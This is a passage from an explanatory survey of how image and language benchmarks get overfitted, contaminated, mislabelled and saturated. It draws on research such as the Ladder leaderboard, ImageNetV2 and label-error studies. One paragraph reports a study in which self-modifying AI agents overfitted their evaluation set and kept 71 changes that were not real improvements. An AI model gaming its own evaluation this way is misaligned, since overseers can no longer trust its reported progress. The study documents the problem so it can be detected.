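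A large company can get more out of a free dataset than a small lab, even though both save the same labelling costs. Suppose both download ImageNet, and the lab can afford to train five networks on it while the company can afford 500. The company will probably find the better design, and if the lab publishes a good idea, the company can test it at a scale the lab cannot match. Companies do use free datasets, as Reddi and colleagues found when they counted company papers.

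Companies also have commercial reasons to give things away. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a leaked Google memo that urged the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". Meta expected that releasing its PyTorch software and Llama models would spread its technology and bring improvements from outsiders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that altruism was not the reason.

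Other writers doubt that access redistributes power at all. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models, concludes from earlier research that computing power, data and expertise create hierarchies even among those who share. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that a large model's published weights, the numbers it learned in training, are useless to all but a small elite with the money and engineers to run them. This may be true of the very largest models, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the academics in Hao and colleagues' study used Llama more than any other family of models, typically with about four GPUs.

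*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) cites writers who say that openness weakens monopolies because small companies and groups can reuse models they could never have built. The case is at least as strong for datasets. If ImageNet had been private, a large company could have paid a few million dollars to make its own. Google did build the much larger JFT-300M for its own use. A small lab would have had to spend as much on labels as on its computers, or work on something else. AlexNet's three researchers relied on a free dataset when they won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

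The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critics mainly care about relative power, and a resource that helps everyone can still widen the gap if rich labs use it better. The other side asks whether small labs can do more with open data than without it, and the evidence suggests they can. The claim that open data lets small labs compete equally with large ones was more convincing in 2012, when two GPUs were enough to train the best image model. Souza and colleagues themselves doubt that the approach behind CIFAR-10 is still viable for leading research, and call for substantial public investment in universities.

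## How public test sets are overfitted, and how much

Because CIFAR-10 is free, thousands of researchers have scored their models on the same 10,000 test images, and most knew earlier scores when they designed their next model. The standard error formula assumes that models are designed without this knowledge. If a laboratory tries many versions of a network and keeps the one that does best on the test images, part of that version's lead may be luck with those particular images. Researchers call the resulting inflation of scores adaptive overfitting. It can happen even if no model trains on a test image, because people use the test scores to choose between models. Contamination is a separate problem, in which the training data contains test images or close copies of them.

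### Why reuse weakens a test score

Suppose a laboratory settles on k models before it looks at the test set, then scores them all on the same n images. Each score may be off by chance, and with more models it becomes likelier that at least one is badly off. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, start from a standard bound on this risk:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

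With 10,000 test images and a 5% limit on the probability of exceeding the margin of error, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 points for 1,000 models. Testing a thousand times as many models adds less than a point because the margin grows only as √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of images.

The bound no longer holds when researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores. In the worst case, the error then grows as √(k/n). For k = 1,000 models and n = 10,000 images, this is √0.1, or about 0.32, so the error could be on the order of 30 points instead of about 2. The formula omits constant factors, so this is only a rough estimate. But if the error in real research grew at close to this rate, a test set would become useless well before the number of models tested on it reached the number of images.

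### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt show how such inflation can arise with an attack that involves no machine learning. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 images, each of a cat or a dog. The organiser keeps the labels secret but reports the score of every submission. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. A typical list gets 5,000 right, give or take about 50. The attacker keeps the 500 or so lists that got at least half right, which were right 50.4% of the time on average. The attacker's final answer for each image is the animal that most of the kept lists chose.

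Each kept list has a slight advantage on these images, and the vote combines these advantages. On average, about 252 of the 500 votes on an image are right, and that number typically varies by about 11 from image to image by chance. The majority is therefore right on about 57% of the images, while the best single list out of 1,000 would score only about 51.6%. On new images, the vote is right half the time. The attacker has gained seven points without learning anything about cats or dogs, and four times as many submissions would roughly double the gain.

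Nobody needs this attack on CIFAR-10, because the download includes the test labels. The attack still matters because honest research can resemble it. Researchers combine the changes that raised the test score and drop the others.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that resists the attack. It shows a new submission's score, rounded, only if that score beats the best so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Random lists soon stop beating the record, which leaves the attacker with nothing more to combine. With a margin of one percentage point, the record can change at most about 100 times, however many entries are submitted.

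Because so little information leaks, the error stays on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n, even if a contestant tries to cheat. Ignoring constants again, this is about 9 points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 images, and about 11 points for a million submissions. The guarantee is much weaker than the one for models fixed in advance, but it weakens only slightly as the number of submissions grows.

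*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an organiser would need about a million test examples for the Ladder to guarantee an error within one percentage point. A cheat can get around the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, because every account starts with no previous best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority vote that defeats the standard Ladder, and finds that adding a little random noise to the scores mostly stops this attack.

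Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant difference. The contestants had barely overfitted, so the Ladder had little overfitting to prevent.

### Tuning on the test images

Researchers tune their models on the same images they use to report results. ImageNet's organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers use the 50,000 validation images as the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that PyTorch's official ImageNet example checks accuracy on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the most accurate version of the network. They found similar practices in the code of several well-known image and language models.

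To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. In each run they drew new training, validation and test sets from a common pool and trained 30 versions of a network with different settings. They then selected the version with the highest validation accuracy and the version with the highest test accuracy. The inflation is the difference in test accuracy between the two.

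Choosing models on the test set inflated scores on all five tasks, but usually by less than the random variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. In many cases, choosing on validation data picked exactly the same model. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every network on the test set, the networks stayed in nearly the same order. Comparing a network tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data is still unfair to the second.

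Thirty versions is a short search compared with that of the whole field, which has been choosing models by their CIFAR-10 scores for more than a decade. Measuring the resulting overfitting requires images that nobody has used before.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the originals. For CIFAR-10, they returned to 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators had not yet withdrawn, and matched the mix of search words within each category. Two graduate students on the team did the work of the original labellers. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team collected Flickr photos uploaded in about the same years as the originals and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check them under nearly the same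 instructions. This test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

If a model does worse on the new images, overfitting is only one possible reason. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. In the formula, a "source" is the imaginary unlimited supply of pictures from which a test set is a sample:

old test − new test = (old test − old source) + (old source − new source) + (new source − new test)

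Each term stands for the model's accuracy on those images. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much accuracy on the old test images overstates the model's performance because researchers used those images to choose it. The second is the distribution gap, which appears if the new procedure yields harder or easier images than the old one. The third is ordinary sampling error, since no one had used the new images to choose a model, and it is only about one or two percentage points for test sets of this size.

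Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
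| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The ranks hardly moved, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

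ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By the first formula, a model that scores 95% on the old CIFAR-10 images scores about 88% on the new ones, and a model that scores 90% drops to about 79%. The gap between the two models grows from 5 points to more than 8.

Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern. The newest models came after years of tuning on the same images, so they had the most opportunity to overfit. If their progress had been illusory, their scores on the new images would have bunched together and the slope would have been below 1.

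Harder images can produce a slope above 1 on their own, so such a slope does not prove that newer networks handle unfamiliar images better. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each network has a skill level and each image has a difficulty, with difficulty following a bell curve. In this model, an increase in difficulty that cuts one network's accuracy from 95% to 87% would cut another's from 85% to 70%. The gap between them grows from 10 to 17 points, a slope of 1.7, although neither network's skill has changed.

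The results are also consistent with a milder kind of overfitting, in which reuse inflated every score by the same amount. That would leave the order and the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would require new images from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Why ImageNetV2 was harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from small differences in how workers had selected the images. For each picture, they calculated a selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its category. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr pictures and checked by hand that the labels in all three were correct.

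Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the main version, which they matched to the selection frequencies of the original images. It fell by 3.2 points on a version limited to pictures that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and rose by 2.1 points on a version made of the most frequently accepted pictures. Choosing among correctly labelled pictures could therefore move accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the networks they tested that outperformed AlexNet.

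*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching in the main version had gone wrong because only about ten workers had judged each picture, which made its selection frequency a noisy estimate. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 unclear pictures, each of which a worker accepts 60% of the time, and 100 clear ones that a worker accepts 90% of the time. With ten workers per picture, about 46 of the unclear pictures and 74 of the clear ones will get nine or more votes. All 120 will look equally good, although more than a third are unclear pictures that got those votes by luck.

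ImageNet's original images had already passed a selection like this, so their high scores were usually accurate. The new Flickr images came from a pool with many more poor candidates, so more of their high scores were due to chance. In the earlier measurement, workers accepted the new images 73% of the time and the original ones 71% of the time. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 judgements per image, workers accepted the new images 80.7% of the time and the original ones 85.2% of the time.

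They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the two sets had matched. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). The remaining drop includes any adaptive overfitting, the effects of any other differences between the two sets of images, and noise that the correction missed. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, a decade of reuse inflated ImageNet scores by at most about five points, and probably by much less.

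The correction also weakened one of the original arguments. The slope for ImageNet fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clearly above 1. Accuracy gains on the old images still carried over almost point for point to the new ones.

### The recovered MNIST digits

MNIST allows a cleaner test. Its makers never distributed 50,000 of the test digits, and these have since been lost, but the NIST collection they came from survives. Yadav and Bottou rewrote the program that had converted NIST's images into MNIST's, correcting it until its output almost matched the known training digits, and then used it to recreate the lost test digits. Nobody had tuned a model on these digits for 25 years. Recreating them also didn't require selecting or labeling new pictures, which left little room for a distribution gap.

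Every method tested made more mistakes on the recovered MNIST digits than on the original test digits. The error rate rose from 0.82% to 1.08% for LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, from 0.41% to 0.51% for ResNet-18, a modern network, and from 0.24% to 0.32% for the best model. These increases are tiny in percentage points, but they mean roughly a quarter to a third more mistakes. The models ranked in almost the same order on both sets, and the same model was best on each.

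The increase in LeNet-5's error rate is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Yet overfitting may not be the main cause. The error rate of the k-nearest neighbours method, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits, rose by almost as much, from 2.95% to 3.19%, and that method has little room to overfit because it has essentially one setting to tune. The official 10,000 digits may be a little easier, since nearly half of them came from 48 Census Bureau employees whose writing was very neat.

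### The Kaggle competitions

Results on three image datasets might not hold elsewhere. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and most using data other than images. Like Netflix, Kaggle bases its leaderboard on one part of the test set, the public split, and decides the winner on the other, the private split. A contestant who has overfitted to the public split should do worse on the private one. Because Kaggle divides the data at random, there is usually no difference in distribution between the splits that could also explain a lower score.

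Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In nearly all of them, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the typical difference was less than about one point. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, scored on a public split of only 3,171 recordings. Worst-case theory gives no guarantee against overfitting when submissions outnumber test examples, but the contest's best entries did slightly better on the private split.

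Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not divided its data randomly, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had a public split of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, which MNIST and CIFAR-10 just meet.

A more sensitive statistical test found signs of mild overfitting in some contests, especially among the top submissions. Kaggle contestants saw only scores and were limited in how often they could submit, whereas CIFAR-10's users can study every test image that a model gets wrong and adjust its design. The Kaggle results may therefore understate the risk of overfitting to CIFAR-10.

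### Why the damage has been mild

One explanation for the limited overfitting is that researchers build similar models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often the two agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong about the same picture. If the models had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on 62% of pictures on average, but they actually agreed on 85%. A new model that fails on nearly the same pictures as an old one has less chance of scoring higher by luck.

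Mania and colleagues calculated how many models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before there was a 5% risk that any score was off by more than a point. The standard method gave about 257,000, and accounting for similarity between the models raised that number about fourfold. The calculation covers only models fixed in advance, and their guarantee needs further assumptions for models chosen after seeing scores.

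Test sets with more categories are also harder to overfit. A random guess between cat and dog is right half the time, but a guess among 1,000 categories is almost always wrong, so a score gives little information about any particular image. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. A later paper, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), worked out how much overfitting is possible.

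Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet. They started from a good model and used its two likeliest answers for each picture, which nearly reduced the problem to a choice between two categories. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack gained about three points. A researcher is unlikely to do this by accident. But the number of categories cannot fully explain why overfitting is low, because 40 of the Kaggle competitions used a scoring rule normally meant for two categories, and they showed little overfitting either.

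Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may unintentionally act like the Ladder algorithm. If they pay attention only to models that clearly beat the previous best, most test results have no influence on later work. This is plausible for a breakthrough like AlexNet, but less convincing for the many papers that claim a record by half a point, since a strict Ladder might not register such a small gain.

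Rankings hold up better than accuracy figures when a test set is reused. Yadav and Bottou give the example of two models that make 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 digits. The second model is still better with 95% confidence even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate widens to half a percentage point, too wide to separate it from the second model's 1.7%. This is consistent with tests on new images, where accuracy changed but the order of the models mostly did not.

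*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning research, describes another idea, from Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. If an expert who has never seen any results on the test set could rebuild a model from a short description, the model cannot have overfitted much to the test images, because the description can hold only a little information about them.

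These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Some may also depend on the habits of human researchers. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that raise their score on a benchmark. The agents adaptively overfitted under several existing methods for deciding which changes to keep, and accepted changes that were not real improvements. With one method, they accepted 71 such changes even though the evaluation set had 10,000 examples.

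### Benchmarks that report several scores

The Ladder works because a single score can be clearly improved only a limited number of times. Many recent benchmarks, especially for language models, report a separate score for each task, and users weigh the tasks differently. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% in mathematics and 90% in translation, a second has 40% in both, and a third has 90% in mathematics and 10% in translation. Each is the best model for some users, so all three would count as records, and each record gives developers new information about the test set.

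In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi worked out how much this weakens the protection. They asked how large a hidden test set must be, when developers respond to earlier results, to report the best score so far accurately for any weighting of the criteria a user might request.

If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test set size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, as it does for models chosen in advance. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size grows as √k, the same rate as without the Ladder. Going from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between these extremes, the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. This is a worst-case result, so it describes what a determined or unlucky developer could do, not what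 usually happens.

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the weakness could be exploited in practice by attacking four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. They took two language models with different strengths and built thousands of random rules for choosing which one would answer each question. They submitted the resulting combinations to a simulated leaderboard, kept those with favourable feedback and merged them by majority vote.

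They compared two kinds of feedback. The first showed only new records in the average score. The second showed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. In the table, the score gap is the largest difference between the best score on the reused questions and the best score on questions the attack never used. A false winner is a final submission that came first on the reused questions but not on the new ones.

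| Benchmark | Score gap, average only | Score gap, all tasks | False winners, average only | False winners, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |
| Average | 4.1 points | 8.4 points | 49% | 95% |

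Each score gap is the 90th percentile of 250 trials, so most trials had smaller gaps. Still, feedback on all tasks roughly doubled the average gap, from 4.1 to 8.4 points, and nearly always produced a false winner. Giving feedback only on the average did not fully solve the problem either. Requiring a larger improvement before showing a score helped, though a wide margin also hides real progress. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8% with feedback on the average and 67% with feedback on all tasks.

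All of these gaps came from deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. Their results do not overturn the findings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where most papers compare a single accuracy figure, but they are a reason not to assume that benchmarks with many scores will resist overfitting as well.

### Test images in the training data

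Test images that also appear in the training set contaminate results even when a model is trained and tested only once. CIFAR-10's creators removed duplicates, but the same photograph can appear on the web with different colours or cropping. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. Most were altered versions of the same photograph, and some were different but very similar photographs.

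Models find such images easy. ResNet-110, a widely used network, had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set but made no mistakes on images with a copy in the training data. On CIFAR-100 its error rate was 26.1% overall and 2.9% on the copied images. The effect on the total score depends on how common the copies are:

inflation = share of copied images × (accuracy on copied images − accuracy on the rest)

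For ResNet-110 this gives about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is much larger because that dataset has more copies and the network misclassifies far more of its other images.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and retested six networks. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's error rates rose by 0.51 and 3.19 points, more than the formula predicts, so the replacement pictures were probably somewhat harder than average. The ranking of the networks did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had been only 0.01 points apart swapped places.

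The number of duplicates depends on what counts as one. An earlier paper by Recht's team, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose and found about 800, or 8% of the test set. Even so, the paper estimates that duplicates explain at most one point of the drop on the new CIFAR-10 images.

Duplicates may still have harmed research, even though the order of the six networks was stable. All six were large enough to memorise the entire training set. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might handle new pictures equally well but fail to memorise the duplicates. It would have scored lower on CIFAR-100, and its inventors might never have published it.

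Models trained on web-scale data face a greater risk, because the test images in ImageNet and CIFAR also came from the web. When OpenAI introduced CLIP, it searched the model's private training images for near-copies of test images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. It also compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the images that had no copies. The two rarely differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the test images had copies.

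The small effect makes sense because CLIP learned from captions, which may not contain the label being tested. If a photograph captioned "our garden in May" later appears in a test of bird species, the caption won't have identified the bird on the fence. But the search may have missed some copies, and nobody outside the company can repeat it. Anyone can run the same search on an open collection such as LAION-5B, as long as the links work.

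## How benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling, the highest result it realistically allows, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This differs from overfitting, which makes scores too high, because saturated scores may be accurate. For example, if everyone in a strong class spells ten easy words correctly, the teacher can't tell from the results who spells best.

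MNIST saturated largely because neural networks became very accurate at the task. The best model's error rate was still only 0.32% on the recovered test digits, which nobody had used for tuning. A benchmark can also be overfitted without being saturated. If overfitting raises scores on a hard test from 50% to 55%, a better model can still score much higher.

### From first scores to the best current ones

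The lowest error rate on MNIST fell from 0.7% in 1999 to 0.23% in 2012, or from 70 mistakes to 23 on 10,000 test digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which is about 13 mistakes, only about ten fewer than in 2012.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.5% for the best method of 2011 to 98.4% for the best network that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019. Google's Vision Transformer, trained partly on private data, reached 99.5% in 2020, misclassifying about 50 of the 10,000 test images.

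ImageNet's history is harder to follow because the usual measure changed. The yearly competition allowed five guesses per image, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates. A trained person mislabels about 5% of the images under this rule, and the 2015 winner was the first to do better. The competition dropped its classification task after 2017. Researchers now usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly on its first guess. *CoCa* (2022) reports 91.0%, and *OmniVec* (2023) reports 92.4%.

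| Year | Model | Error rate, five guesses | Accuracy, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 56.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | – |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 78.2% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | – |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | – | 88.4% |
| 2022 | CoCa | – | 91.0% |
| 2023 | OmniVec | – | 92.4% |

Competition entries often combined several networks, so the two figures in a row do not always describe the same system.

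The current record is uncertain. Srivastava and Sharma (2025) report 93.6% in *OmniVec2* after further training on ImageNet, though their paper also gives a figure of 89.3%. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, call EVA-02 the best-performing model and measured its accuracy at about 90% on part of the dataset. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) report about 96% in *StableTTA*, but this figure is not comparable with the others. They fed the model test images in batches of 16, sorted so that 92% of a typical batch belonged to one category, and combined its predictions within each batch. This could suit a video camera that sees the same object many times, but on ImageNet the sorting gives the model a strong hint about the correct category.

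By any of these figures, the leading models gained more than 30 points in the seven years before 2019 and have gained only a few since.

### What sets the ceiling

A model can get a perfect score on a benchmark only by repeating every error in the test labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They used trained models to flag doubtful labels, then showed flagged examples to five paid workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose it as the single right answer. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

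| Test images | Label errors found | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The best methods make about 13 mistakes on the MNIST test set, where 15 labels are doubtful. On the CIFAR-10 test set, they make about 50 mistakes, and 54 labels are doubtful. The mistakes and the doubtful labels may not be on the same images, but there is clearly almost no improvement left to measure. A model that sets a new record may just have matched a few more wrong labels.

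ImageNet's true error rate is higher than the table's figure, because the workers checked only flagged images. When experts examined a sample of the unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of them. About 89% of all images were unflagged, so this adds roughly 14 percentage points and brings the total to around 20%. Many of the images counted as errors show two things but have a label for only one. Excluding those images, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

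Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation images, allowing several right answers for each image. They collected suggestions from six models and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each suggested label. Beyer and colleagues then scored the original labels as if they were a model's answers, and got 90.0%. Two recent models scored about 90.5%, so by this measure they were slightly more reliable than the labels they were being tested against.

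Progress on the original labels had also become less meaningful. A one-point gain on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

Models can keep gaining points on ImageNet despite its label errors, partly because they can learn the habits of the people and search engines behind the labels. More than three-quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had presumably learned from the training images what kind of picture a search for "desktop computer" tends to return.

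### ImageNet's labels in 2026

The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images, marking the objects a person would notice at first sight. They worked on related categories together and could see suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories, and that a third of the images show objects from more than one category.

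The annotators, who are still checking their work, were not wildlife experts, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. But 12% is not far from the 9% implied by the earlier expert review, so the rough size of the problem seems clear.

Their results also allow an estimate of how much a model gains from wrong labels. EVA-02 matched the original label on 91.3% of the 48,114 images that show at least one valid category, or about 43,940 images. The annotators accepted the original label on at most about 42,570 of these. On the other 1,370 or so, EVA-02 got credit for an answer the annotators had rejected, which accounts for nearly three points of its score. Some of these matches may be due to visual similarity, since one of the wrong labels names a desert snake that a non-expert could hardly tell from the correct one.

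### What corrected labels do to rankings

Corrections change the order of the best models less than one might expect. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on both sets of labels. These are the top seven, together with the best of the three general-purpose models that also handle language:

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
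| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8 | 8 |

The new scoring accepts any valid label, so most scores rise. Models that learned mainly from captions or general data gain more than those trained closely on ImageNet's labels. The top two models keep their places, but the next five, which were within about two points of one another, change order. A researcher choosing between EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP 2 would pick a different model depending on which set of labels they used.

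Northcutt and colleagues also found that the order of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed after they corrected the labels. They then looked only at the images for which workers had agreed on a different label. On these, NASNet fell from first to 29th place with the corrected labels, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that matches a wrong label misses the right one. But the reversal could matter for a company with messier data. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of these relabeled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

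### Measuring saturation in 60 language benchmarks

The largest study of saturation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), examined 60 benchmarks for language models rather than image benchmarks. It classifies a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the ceiling, and as stagnated if only the first condition holds. For example, five models that all score about 30% may be stuck on a problem that a later model will solve.

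To measure saturation, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and m is the effective number of test examples, then

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the variation expected by chance, and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

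The usual formula for the standard error would set m equal to n, the actual number of test examples. Akhtar and colleagues use √n by default, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. This choice makes a great difference for a dataset as large as ImageNet. Suppose the best model scores 91.0% on 50,000 images and the fifth-best 90.5%:

| Choice of m | m | R | Saturation index |
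|---|---|---|---|
| √n (the default) | 224 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| n (the full sample) | 50,000 | 2.73 | 0.0006 |

The same two scores give very high saturation with the default and almost none with the full sample. To bring the index below 0.7, the top five scores would have to be spread over about 1.7 points with the default, but only about 0.1 points with the full sample.

The default discards most of the precision that a large test set provides. Even the full-sample version overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the two scores as independent when models tested on the same images share many of their mistakes. Caution is still reasonable, because the standard error covers only chance variation in the choice of images, not wrong labels or unequal tuning. A half-point lead on ImageNet can be statistically solid and still mean little when 12% of the labels are wrong. The default may therefore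 lead to a sensible conclusion on ImageNet, but it doesn't measure either of these problems.

The index also does not test the second half of the definition. It takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models scoring between 30.0% and 30.5% on 50,000 examples would get an index of 0.99, slightly higher than that of the models scoring 91%.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The count depends heavily on the default sample size. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full sample size, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same saturation band, out of five. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much weaker than the finding that some are more saturated than others.

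In a joint analysis of many properties, benchmark age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant when age was considered alone. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, but this is partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a lower value for a larger test set, even when the pair of scores is the same.

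Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and hidden test sets, and concluded that hiding the answers does not prevent saturation. Their sample of 56 public benchmarks and only four hidden ones is too small to settle this. If hidden benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that hiding the answers helps. None of the 60 benchmarks used images.

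### High scores and unreliable vision

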